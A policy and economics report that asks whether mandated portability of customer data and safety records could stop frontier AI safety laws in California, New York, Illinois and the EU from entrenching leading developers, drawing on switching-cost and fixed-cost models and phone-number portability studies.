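# Could mandated portability keep AI safety regulation from entrenching the leading developers?

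## The claim that safety rules protect leading AI developers, and four kinds of portability

AI safety regulation deals with severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train those models. California enacted the first American law of this type in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. The European Union's AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models. Most of the duties are to disclose information. A developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe each new model when it is released, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

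Critics argue that rules of this kind protect the companies they regulate. Writing plans, running tests and hiring auditors costs money, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales can absorb the expense more easily than one that is still catching up. One proposed remedy is a portability mandate, a legal duty to let something move from one firm or authority to another and be useful there. For example, customers in many countries can keep their telephone number when they change carrier. For AI, the thing that moves could be a customer's data, or the test results, documents and monitoring software that developers produce to satisfy a regulator.

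### The economic terms

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is one trying to get in or catch up. When a discount chain builds a store in a town that the same supermarket has served for thirty years, the chain is the entrant and the supermarket is the incumbent.

A switching cost is the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier. For example, a photographer who changes camera brand has to buy new lenses. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep customers with a supplier they would otherwise leave. A family that dislikes its photo-storage service, for instance, may keep paying for it because it holds fifteen years of albums.

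A fixed compliance cost is a cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with a firm's sales. If every café pays the same fee for a yearly fire inspection, the fee adds ten times as much to the cost of each lunch at a café that serves 40 lunches a day as at one that serves 400. If the fee closes the smaller café, the larger one gains customers without improving its food. This is entrenchment, a lasting advantage for incumbents that does not come from a better or cheaper product.

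### Who makes the claim

In Washington, the claim is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's largest firms bend regulation to their own benefit. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics fear safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The immediate dispute was over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that these models are harder to keep safe because the developer cannot withdraw access or update the safeguards after release. Researchers, start-ups and open-model advocates respond that broad access is essential for competition and science.

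Some of the suspicion comes from timing. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial lead. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reported a similar reaction to OpenAI and Anthropic's September 2026 proposals for slowing frontier AI development and for US-led technical standards.

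Conservative and free-market institutes argue that the whole safety agenda protects leading AI developers. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* warns of "regulatory capture that cements one or two current leaders and blocks upstarts". The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, listed New York's frontier AI law among the ten worst state AI measures and complained of "mountains of paperwork".

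A rule's effect on competition depends little on the motives behind it. A rule that a self-interested company lobbied for may cost its rivals nothing, and a rule that legislators wrote in good faith may drive them out. The critics combine two complaints. One is that the cost of paperwork, tests and audits weighs more on small firms. The other is that a rule may prohibit what some developers do. If a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, for example, an open-weight developer could not comply however much it spent, and a transferable safety record would not help. Portability addresses only the complaint about cost. The three state laws contain no such withdrawal duty, and where they deal with securing model weights, they refer to unreleased ones.

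### The reply

Defenders answer that the laws spare small firms and mostly require what the leading developers were already doing, and that complying costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

The California legislature wrote the aim of sparing small firms into SB 53. The act's findings, as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also state that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that reporting was uneven. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same passage about existing practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that across the country the most demanding bills failed, while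 modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This happened in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* argues that safety testing is inexpensive relative to training, and it blames the AI market's consolidation on training costs and other features of the market's structure. This is a sensible point about the companies now at the frontier, but it applies less well to a firm that has the computing power and lacks the specialists to do the testing.

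Defenders of the answer about existing practice tend to overlook who bears the burden. A law that turns the leaders' habits into duties costs the leaders almost nothing extra, because they already have the staff, frameworks and test suites. A firm that reaches the threshold for the first time has to put all of these in place. The fact that the laws copy the leaders is therefore a good reason to think the total burden is small, but also a reason to think newcomers bear most of it.

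The leading developers' lobbying record is mixed evidence for this claim. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), and OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of "reverse federalism", in which large states set a national rule by passing matching laws. Smaller start-ups had joined the leaders in asking for a single federal standard, since conflicting state laws burden them too. But in Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing every six months and public reports on the findings, while OpenAI endorsed one without these requirements. This split fits poorly with a common plan to raise rivals' costs, though either company might still welcome that effect.

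### What the laws require

The three state acts share a template. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The acts address the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, because a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or violent crime unsupervised, or escapes control.

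Every frontier developer has light duties. With each new frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report giving the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The heavy duties fall on large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, tests against them, uses outside evaluators and guards unreleased weights. It must review the framework yearly and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise the model's risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal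 use of its models.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act began with different provisions and thresholds, but the final version follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds a registration system. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its ownership and paying a share of the regulator's running costs. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and academic research at accredited New York colleges is exempt.

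Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Because the audit covers compliance, the auditor does not have to run new tests on the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from transparency to verification.

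The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and postpones only two duties, the framework and the audit, to January 1, 2028. Transparency and incident reports therefore begin in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives both dates but lists those reports in the same sentence as the 2028 duties.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and stress-test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers that release a model openly are exempt from most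 of the documentation duties unless it poses systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
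| Computing line | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 for presumed systemic risk |
| Revenue line for heavy duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes | Yes | No |

John Bailey compares the three states in *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in October 2026. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The institute favors free markets, so his position suggests that free-market advocates are divided. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence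 and Convergence in AI Regulation* similarly predicts that many developers will meet the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, the Illinois audit may matter well outside Illinois.

### The thresholds and their weak points

The revenue threshold spares small firms, but obligations jump once a firm crosses it. A developer with sales of $499 million owes a short report per model. At $501 million it owes the framework, the risk summaries, the quarterly reports, the state fees and, in Illinois, an audit due 90 days after it first qualifies or in January 2028, whichever is later. If all this cost $5 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, it would amount to 1 percent of revenue for a firm that had just crossed the threshold and 0.01 percent for one with sales of $50 billion. The fixed compliance cost therefore weighs most, relative to size, on companies that have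 only recently grown large enough to threaten the leaders.

Revenue is also a rough measure of how established a company is in AI. The acts count gross revenue from any business, so a large retailer or carmaker that trains its first frontier model starts in the heavy tier, while a start-up with billions from investors but few sales stays in the light tier.

Critics have objected to the computing threshold for longer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics in the debate over SB 1047 warned that a fixed number might come to cover routine development and miss smaller models that reach dangerous abilities through more efficient training. New York's first version also had a cost test, set at more than $100 million for training, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version follows California's definition,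 which has no cost test, so less wealthy developers will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

There is now an example of what the critics feared about efficient training. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws also count operations used for reinforcement learning, and *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on social media that Kaplan's figure includes them. A commenter there added that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

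If so, Anthropic could release a leading model without having to publish anything about it under the state laws. The transparency report and risk summaries are required only for frontier models, and a model below the threshold is not one, however capable. A company with a single model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it has to report only on the models above it. An entrant that trained as efficiently would escape the laws altogether.

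This makes the current laws less of a barrier, since a rival may be able to reach the frontier without meeting the definition. But it also gives legislators a reason to lower the threshold or replace it, and a lower threshold would cover more of the smaller developers. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and others, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

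Under the enacted state laws, then, the complaint about cost has real force only for a rival that trains above 10^26 operations, has recently passed $500 million in revenue and has not yet built a safety department. There cannot be many such firms. The EU's lower threshold covers smaller developers, and the next round of American bills might too.

### Four kinds of portability

People who propose portability as a remedy may mean different things by it. Four kinds are worth separating because they address two different problems: customers who cannot leave an incumbent, and rivals who cannot afford to comply.

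Customer portability means that a customer can move data, history or an account to a rival supplier. An accounting firm that has used one AI assistant for two years may have stored conversations, written standing instructions and connected the assistant to its files. If the firm could move all of that to a competitor in an afternoon, switching would be easier and an entrant would have a better chance of winning its business, but the entrant's audit bill would not change. Customer portability therefore addresses the complaint about compliance costs only indirectly. It would let an entrant spread its fixed cost over more sales, but only if customers moved.

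The other three kinds concern safety records and tools, and they do nothing for the accounting firm.

Cross-regulator reuse means that several authorities accept one safety record. The state laws already allow a limited form of it. A developer may publish its transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the system card that many developers release with a model, and nothing prevents it from using the same card in all three states. Illinois also calls for the risk summaries to be machine-readable. California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to their own. Illinois allows this for its whole act, provided that the federal rule also requires comparable audits. As of July 2026, however, Axios found that the United States had no detailed federal safety standards for models, which left little to designate. None of the three acts treats compliance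 with another state's law as sufficient. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have deemed a developer compliant with a duty if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act.

Reusing compliance work across regulators saves money for any firm that answers to several authorities, and the leading developers answer to all of them. The saving is proportionally larger for a smaller firm, but only if the heavy duties apply to it.

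Downstream reuse means that a model's safety record passes to the firms that adapt the model or build on it. A company that makes hospital software using someone else's model could rely on the developer's tests for general hazards and pay only for its own medical tests. The EU Act takes a step in this direction by requiring providers to inform the companies that build on their models. However, downstream reuse helps the frontier developers' customers more often than their rivals. A firm that relies on one supplier's records for compliance may also find it harder to switch suppliers, especially if each developer's records come in a different form.

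Cross-developer reuse means that one developer relies on evidence, tests or tools that another developer paid for. Of the four kinds of portability, it would help rivals most directly, by sparing entrants some of the work the leaders have already done, but it also faces the most obvious obstacles. A test result describes one particular model, so tests and software are more likely to transfer to an entrant's model than results are. Confidentiality is another obstacle. All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. In Illinois, a developer may forbid its auditor to copy, keep or remove the material under review, and the auditor's working papers are exempt from the state's freedom of information law even if they reach the regulator. Legislators had good reasons for these protections, since the papers may describe how to misuse a model. But the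 protections also let developers withhold much of the evidence that entrants would most want to use.

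## Economic models of switching costs and of fixed compliance costs

Customer portability is meant to lower switching costs, and reuse of safety records is meant to lower fixed compliance costs. Economists model the two separately. Both sets of models give portability some support, but only under certain conditions, and in one model of switching costs a mandate can help the incumbent.

### Discounts first, higher prices later

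Banks give gifts to people who open an account, and printer makers sell printers cheaply and charge a lot for the ink. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. It arises when changing supplier is costly and sellers do not commit to future prices.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, set out the simplest model of switching costs. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs either firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing firms between periods costs the customer s. In the second period, the firm that lost the first will go as low as its cost, c₂, so switching to it would cost the customer c₂ + s in total. The firm that already has the customer can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and make a profit of s. Both firms foresee this profit, so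 in the first period they bid the price down to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as without a switching cost.

Suppose serving a customer costs $100 in each of two periods and switching costs the customer $30. The customer pays $70 and then $130. If a portability mandate cuts the switching cost to $10, the customer pays $90 and then $110. The total is $200 either way, so the mandate changes only the timing of the payments.

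Farrell and Klemperer treat this result as a benchmark and spend much of their survey on why it fails. One reason is that firms cannot always give customers the later profit in advance. A price below zero would attract people who take the money and never buy again, and firms may spend the profit on advertising instead. Another is that a firm often has to charge old and new customers the same price, so a firm with many locked-in customers gains more from charging them a high price than from cutting it to win new ones. Economists call such a firm a "fat cat". Its rivals can then charge more too.

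The effect of switching costs on prices also depends on whether customers expect a price cut to last. If they do, switching costs make them more responsive to it, because they expect to stay for years and the lasting saving counts for more than a slight preference for one product today. Firms then compete harder. If customers expect the low price to disappear once they have signed up, they respond less, and prices rise. Farrell and Klemperer consider the second case more usual and conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits on balance. In 2006 they knew of no convincing evidence on profits beyond a laboratory experiment. Direct evidence on prices comes mainly from studies of phone number portability.

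A mandate that reduces switching costs will usually lower average prices, though it also tends to make introductory offers less generous. It can raise average prices where customers expect introductory offers to last.

The effect of switching costs on entry depends on the entrant's size. They help a small firm when incumbents keep prices high to profit from their old customers, because the firm can undercut them and survive by selling to first-time buyers. They hurt a larger entrant that has to take existing customers from its rivals to cover its costs. Farrell and Klemperer argue that large-scale entry is harder than it should be, even after counting the real cost of switching, because an entrant with a single price must give every customer a discount large enough to persuade the most reluctant one it needs.

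A new developer that has to recover the cost of training a frontier model tends to need many customers, so customer portability should help it more than it helps a start-up with a specialised product. This advantage shrinks if the market is growing fast, because the developer can then reach a large scale without winning customers from its rivals.

### What locks in AI customers

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the switching costs AI customers face. They include accumulated conversations and the personalisation built on them, the set-up and access rights that connect a model to a company's other systems, and prompt libraries and internal tests tuned to one model's behaviour. According to the paper, these costs are real but can be overcome when the difference in price and performance is large enough.

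Their evidence on size comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the text processed there, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well. This is weak evidence of lock-in because changing models on OpenRouter is comparatively easy, so the preference for closed models may owe more to quality, trust or habit.

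AI may reduce some of these costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that software agents could handle migration work such as converting data formats and testing connections. Lock-in that came only from this labour would then disappear, but customers would still be tied to a provider by context they cannot export, such as a history of interactions that has trained a better model for them.

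### When portability helps the incumbent

Lam and Liu (2019), in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, show how context of this kind can make a portability rule hurt entrants. In their model, the incumbent has no competitors in the first period, and customers decide how much data to give it. Giving more data improves the service but takes time and reduces their privacy. In the second period, an entrant may appear with a better basic service, and customers decide whether to switch.

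Customers who move can take a share λ of their data with them. They cannot take what the incumbent has inferred from the data, such as a profile that produces personalised recommendations. The European Union's general data protection law draws the same line: its right to portability covers data that a person has provided and excludes data that the firm has derived. Lam and Liu write v for the value of these derived services per unit of data, on a scale where a unit of data is worth 1 to the customer in the basic service. If the customer gave the incumbent an amount q, the entrant's service must be better by more than

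(1 − λ + v) × q

before the customer will move. A higher λ makes the bracket smaller, and this is the effect that legislators want. But it also makes q larger. Data that will keep its value after a move is more worth providing, so customers give the incumbent more of it at the start, and the incumbent's derived services improve.

The arithmetic is simplest if customers are almost sure that they will eventually move, because q is then proportional to 1 + λ. Without derived services (v = 0), going from no portability to full portability lowers the bar for the entrant from 1 to 0. With v = 3, the same change raises it from 4 to 6.

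For every increase in portability to raise the bar, v must exceed 2, meaning the derived services are worth more to the customer than the same data is in the basic service over both periods. The equations also imply that, where the incumbent's analysis uses only the customer's own data, portability raises the bar only if the entrant already has a better than even chance of clearing it.

That restriction disappears when the analysis pools all customers' data. Each customer then ignores the benefit their data brings to others, and Lam and Liu find that portability is more likely to make entry harder. This case more closely resembles an AI developer that trains on its users' conversations.

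Lam and Liu's model has no prices, so an entrant cannot pay people to move. Customers are identical and use one service at a time, although many people use several AI assistants. The result also depends on what firms can choose. Jeon and Menicucci (2023), in *Data Portability and Competition*, point out that Krämer and Stüdlein reached the opposite conclusion in a similar model where the incumbent decides how much of its users' data to disclose. In that model, portability leads the incumbent to disclose more, and users who value privacy respond by providing less. Still, Lam and Liu's argument is a reason to look closely at a mandate's scope. A rule that let customers export their raw conversations but not the profile built on them would leave the incumbent with the part that is hardest to replace.

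### Smaller gifts at the start

Jeon and Menicucci ask whether customers gain from portability when firms compete for them from the start. In their model, two equal firms compete over two periods, and in the second each can offer a special price to the other's customers. Firms cannot charge less than zero in the first period, so they compete with gifts, such as free data storage. A dollar spent on gifts is usually worth only a fraction of a dollar to the customer, and Jeon and Menicucci call that fraction the pass-through rate.

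Portability makes the firms compete harder later, because customers can leave. It also makes each customer less profitable to win, so firms offer smaller gifts to attract them. Under the model's equations, ignoring discounting, a $3 fall in the switching cost means that a customer who stays pays $1 less in the second period. A customer who switches saves $3 but pays the rival $1 more, for a gain of $2. At most half of the customers switch, so the average gain is between $1 and $1.50. The gift shrinks by $2. If customers enjoyed half of its value, they lose $1 from the smaller gift, so portability leaves them better off or no worse off overall. If they enjoyed three quarters or more, they lose at least $1.50, so portability leaves them worse off or no better off. If they enjoyed between half and three quarters, the result depends on the size of the switching cost.

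In Jeon and Menicucci's model, portability raises both firms' profits when gifts are a worthwhile way to attract customers, because each firm can more easily win customers from the other. Established firms may therefore support a portability mandate even if they intend to keep their position. But the model has no entrant, so its result concerns what customers pay and does not show whether newcomers would gain ground.

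### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

None of these models includes a compliance cost. The standard model for fixed costs is the circular market in Salop's *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods* (1979). It can be pictured as a lake with L households spread evenly around the shore and n cafés at equal distances. Each household buys one coffee and bears a cost of t per unit of distance walked. Distance can also represent taste, so that a customer close to a firm likes its product and t measures how much a poor match bothers them.

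The shore has a length of 1, so neighbouring cafés are 1/n apart. Let one café charge p while the others charge P. A household at distance x from the first café finds the two nearest cafés equally attractive when

p + tx = P + t(1/n − x),

which gives x = 1/(2n) + (P − p)/(2t). The café draws customers from both sides, so it sells L(1/n + (P − p)/t) coffees. If each coffee costs c to make, the most profitable price, once all cafés charge the same, is

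p = c + t/n.

Each café then sells L/n coffees with a mark-up of t/n and earns tL/n² before paying its fixed cost F. New cafés open as long as these earnings exceed F. Entry stops when tL/n² = F, or

n = √(tL/F).

Now add a fixed compliance cost C, and suppose that firms can reuse a share r of the work. They might reuse another regulator's file, another developer's tests or a common tool. Each firm pays only (1 − r)C, so

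n = √(tL/(F + (1 − r)C)).

The percentage change in the number of firms depends only on how large the remaining compliance cost is compared with F, not on t or L. The table applies the formula to illustrative numbers, in millions of dollars a year, which are not estimates of any real firm's costs.

| Other fixed costs (F) | Compliance cost (C) | Reusable share (r) | Change in number of firms | Change in mark-up |
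|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | −15.5% | +18.3% |
| 50 | 20 | one half | −8.7% | +9.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | one half | −0.5% | +0.5% |

Reuse recovers nearly half of the lost entry when F is 50, but when F is 1,000 there is almost no lost entry to recover. Without reuse, C has to reach about 23 percent of F before it reduces the number of firms by a tenth. The case for mandating reuse therefore depends largely on who has to comply. It is weak for companies that pay for their own frontier training runs, if those runs cost far more than compliance. It is stronger for smaller developers that a lower computing threshold would bring in, and for firms that adapt somebody else's model. Where a given firm falls depends on its actual compliance costs, which studies of other industries and of AI rules have tried to estimate.

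A compliance cost that grows with sales would have no effect on n, because every firm would add it to c and pass it on to customers. A regulator's fee set as a percentage of revenue is close to this, while a flat-price audit is a fixed cost.

Having fewer firms is not necessarily worse for society. Gu and Wenzel (2026), in *Product differentiation, economies of scale and entry*, show that free entry in Salop's model produces at least twice as many firms as is efficient, since part of each newcomer's revenue is taken from its neighbours. The compliance cost is still a loss unless it improves safety, and customers bear all of it because firms earn nothing above their costs before or after the rule.

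### When only newcomers pay

If every firm pays C, no firm in Salop's model gains from it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) similarly finds that when an incumbent competes with an entrant, a fixed expense common to both cancels out of the comparison unless it is large enough to change which firms take part. To entrench incumbents, a cost must fall on entrants and not on incumbents, as when a safety law requires what the leaders already do.

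Adapting the formula shows the effect. With F = 50 and tL = 5,000, ten incumbents each just cover their costs. The new rule costs them nothing extra, but a newcomer must spend 20 to comply. If the market then grows until tL = 7,000, each incumbent earns 70 before fixed costs and makes a profit of 20. An eleventh firm would earn about 58, enough to cover the original fixed cost of 50 but not the new total of 70. It stays out, and each incumbent keeps a profit that entry would have cut to about 8.

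The newcomer would enter only if it could reuse at least about 61 percent of the compliance work. If it could reuse half, its costs would be 60 and it would still stay out. In a market with few firms, portability may therefore have no effect until it reaches a threshold, where a small increase may let in a new competitor. The percentages in the table change smoothly, so they don't show this threshold.

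### Where the formula fits frontier AI badly

Salop's firms are equal in size, and their products differ only in which tastes they suit. Frontier developers' models differ in quality, and a clearly better one can take customers from all its rivals at once. Developers also choose how much to spend on training, whereas F in the formula is given. Gu and Wenzel point to work by the economist John Sutton and others on costs that firms choose. In that work, firms may respond to a growing market by investing more, and the number of firms can fall. If the leaders keep raising the cost of staying at the frontier, there will be few of them whatever happens to C.

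The formula also assumes that every firm pays compliance costs from its first day, whereas the heavy duties in the American state laws begin only above the revenue threshold. Finally, the formula assigns no cost to r, but somebody has to produce the evidence that others reuse, and a developer that has to share its tests with rivals may spend less on making them.

Easier switching also does not necessarily mean more firms. If customers cared half as much about the match between their needs and a product, t would halve, mark-ups would fall, and the market would support 29 percent fewer firms. The parallel with portability is loose, because t describes tastes rather than switching costs. But a mandate that makes competing AI services easier to switch between could lower prices and leave less revenue to cover fixed costs.

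### Safety effort when customers can leave

The effects of portability discussed so far are on prices and entry. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, argue that customer portability can make AI products safer. Their model has a vendor, a business customer that deploys the vendor's system, and a regulator. The vendor chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring produces evidence, which the regulator needs in order to punish the vendor and which the customer can use to obtain compensation or threaten to leave.

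Lock-in weakens the last step. A customer that cannot credibly threaten to leave gains less from any evidence it collects, so it monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to be punished, so it puts in less effort and meets only the visible requirements for winning contracts. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, in which the paperwork is in order but the harm remains.

In one worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor makes no effort. The switching cost is an index, set at 9 for high lock-in and 1 after a portability reform.

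| Setting | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's safety effort | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audits | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Portability alone cuts expected harm by about 27 percent. The fall to zero in the last row is due to the audits. Burnat and Davidson calculate that audits less than half as strong as those in the example would eliminate harm whatever the switching cost. Without audits, the model's equations still give an expected harm of about 0.21 when the switching cost is zero. Burnat and Davidson describe audit rights as the strongest single lever in the model, provided that auditors have independent access and penalties are credible. They expect portability to matter most in sectors where customers stand to lose a lot from a failure and know how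 to monitor for one.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and its mechanism has not been tested. A more important limit is that the model has only one vendor. Burnat and Davidson set the customer's ability to leave as a number and include no rival to switch to, so the model cannot show whether portability makes the market less concentrated. If there were only two or three suppliers with similar safety practices, the threat to leave would be weaker than a low switching cost suggests.

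Related models of AI safety share this limit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among the firms that build on a model generally leads to more investment in safety, but its main version has only one model provider. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also assume a single developer of a general-purpose model, which specialist firms adapt for uses such as healthcare. They find that a weak safety requirement on the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer knows the specialists must reach the required level anyway and does less safety work itself. Legislators who tried to spare new frontier developers by moving safety duties to downstream firms would run this risk.

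Burnat and Davidson's model also leaves out the cost of audits, so a stronger audit regime raises the vendor's exposure to penalties but not its compliance costs. In Salop's formula, the price of an annual audit is part of C, which a newcomer has to cover from smaller sales. The measure that improves safety most in Burnat and Davidson's model is therefore a barrier to entry in Salop's, unless newcomers can reuse enough of the work that an audit requires.

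## Before-and-after studies of phone number portability

In economic theory, a portability rule can raise or lower prices and help or hurt entrants, so its effects have to be measured in markets where governments have imposed one. Phone numbers provide good evidence because many countries have required portability, starting at different dates, and in each country what customers transfer is the same, their phone number.

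### What the mandates required

Before portability, customers who changed carriers had to change their phone numbers. A plumber who switched had to tell every customer, reprint business cards and miss some calls. Mobile number portability requires carriers to let departing customers keep their whole number, including the prefix. According to *Mobile Number Portability* (Buehler and Haucap, 2004), Singapore introduced it first, in 1997, and the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and the Netherlands followed in 1999. The United States adopted it in November 2003, and most of western Europe had it by 2004.

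In the Philippines, a customer gets a nine-digit code from the old carrier and gives it to the new one. The new carrier sends the request to a clearing house, a central operator shared by all the carriers, which carries out the technical transfer. The new carrier then activates the number. The carriers have 48 hours to finish and may not charge the customer (Olivo, Flores and Bañez 2025, *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act (RA No. 11202)*, a study for the Philippine Competition Commission).

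Mandated number portability does not remove other switching costs, such as minimum contract terms, handsets that work on only one network and the effort of comparing tariffs. In South Korea, portability cut average switching costs by more than 35 percent, according to research summarised in Lyons's *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*.

### Separating the rule from the trend

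Mobile prices were falling in most countries during these years, so a fall after portability proves little by itself. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the price change in a market that adopted portability with the change in a similar market that did not. Suppose a one-minute call costs 20 cents in two countries. One adopts portability and its price falls to 15 cents, while the other does not and its price falls to 17 cents. The first country's price would probably have dropped by 3 cents anyway, so the estimated effect of portability is a 2-cent reduction.

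The method assumes that the two prices would otherwise have moved in parallel. Staggered adoption makes this assumption easier to defend. A country that adopted in 2004 can serve as a comparison until then for one that adopted in 2001, and a coincidence in one country matters less when there are many adoption dates. The estimates would still be biased if governments acted when prices were about to change for other reasons. Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria (2022), in *Out of the Trap*, argue that carriers had little influence over the timing of adoption, which depended mainly on political priorities and technical readiness.

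However, carriers know in advance when the rule will take effect. Keller, Miller and Wei (2010), in *A Steady State Approach to a Network Externality Market With Switching Costs*, found that prices began to fall two quarters before that date, perhaps because carriers were trying to sign customers to long contracts while they still could. A study that counts those quarters as "before" understates the effect, because prices had already dropped.

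An older American reform allows an unusually clean comparison. Companies that advertised toll-free 800 numbers could not keep them when they changed long-distance carriers, because the three digits after 800 identified the carrier. A new switching system made the numbers portable on May 1, 1993. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, examined 219 contracts that AT&T filed for large business customers between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free service, and the others, which serve as the comparison group, covered only services that had always been portable.

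After portability, toll-free prices fell by about 14 percent for the average customer and by more on larger contracts. Portability had no significant effect on the contracts without toll-free service. The market was growing fast, and the regulator required AT&T to charge old and new customers the same price. Viard found that, even in this market, the carriers' incentive to charge existing customers more outweighed their incentive to keep prices low to attract new customers, whom switching costs made more valuable.

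### Prices

Most studies of mobile phones also find that portability lowered prices. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, used quarterly data from 47 carriers in 15 EU countries between 1999 and 2006. They treated the European Commission's mandate as an outside shock because it came from above the national level. They found that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15 percent. It also raised consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to customers and what they pay for it, by at least €2.15 per person per quarter, or €880 million across the 15 countries. That increase was 15 percent of the total rise in consumer surplus over the period.

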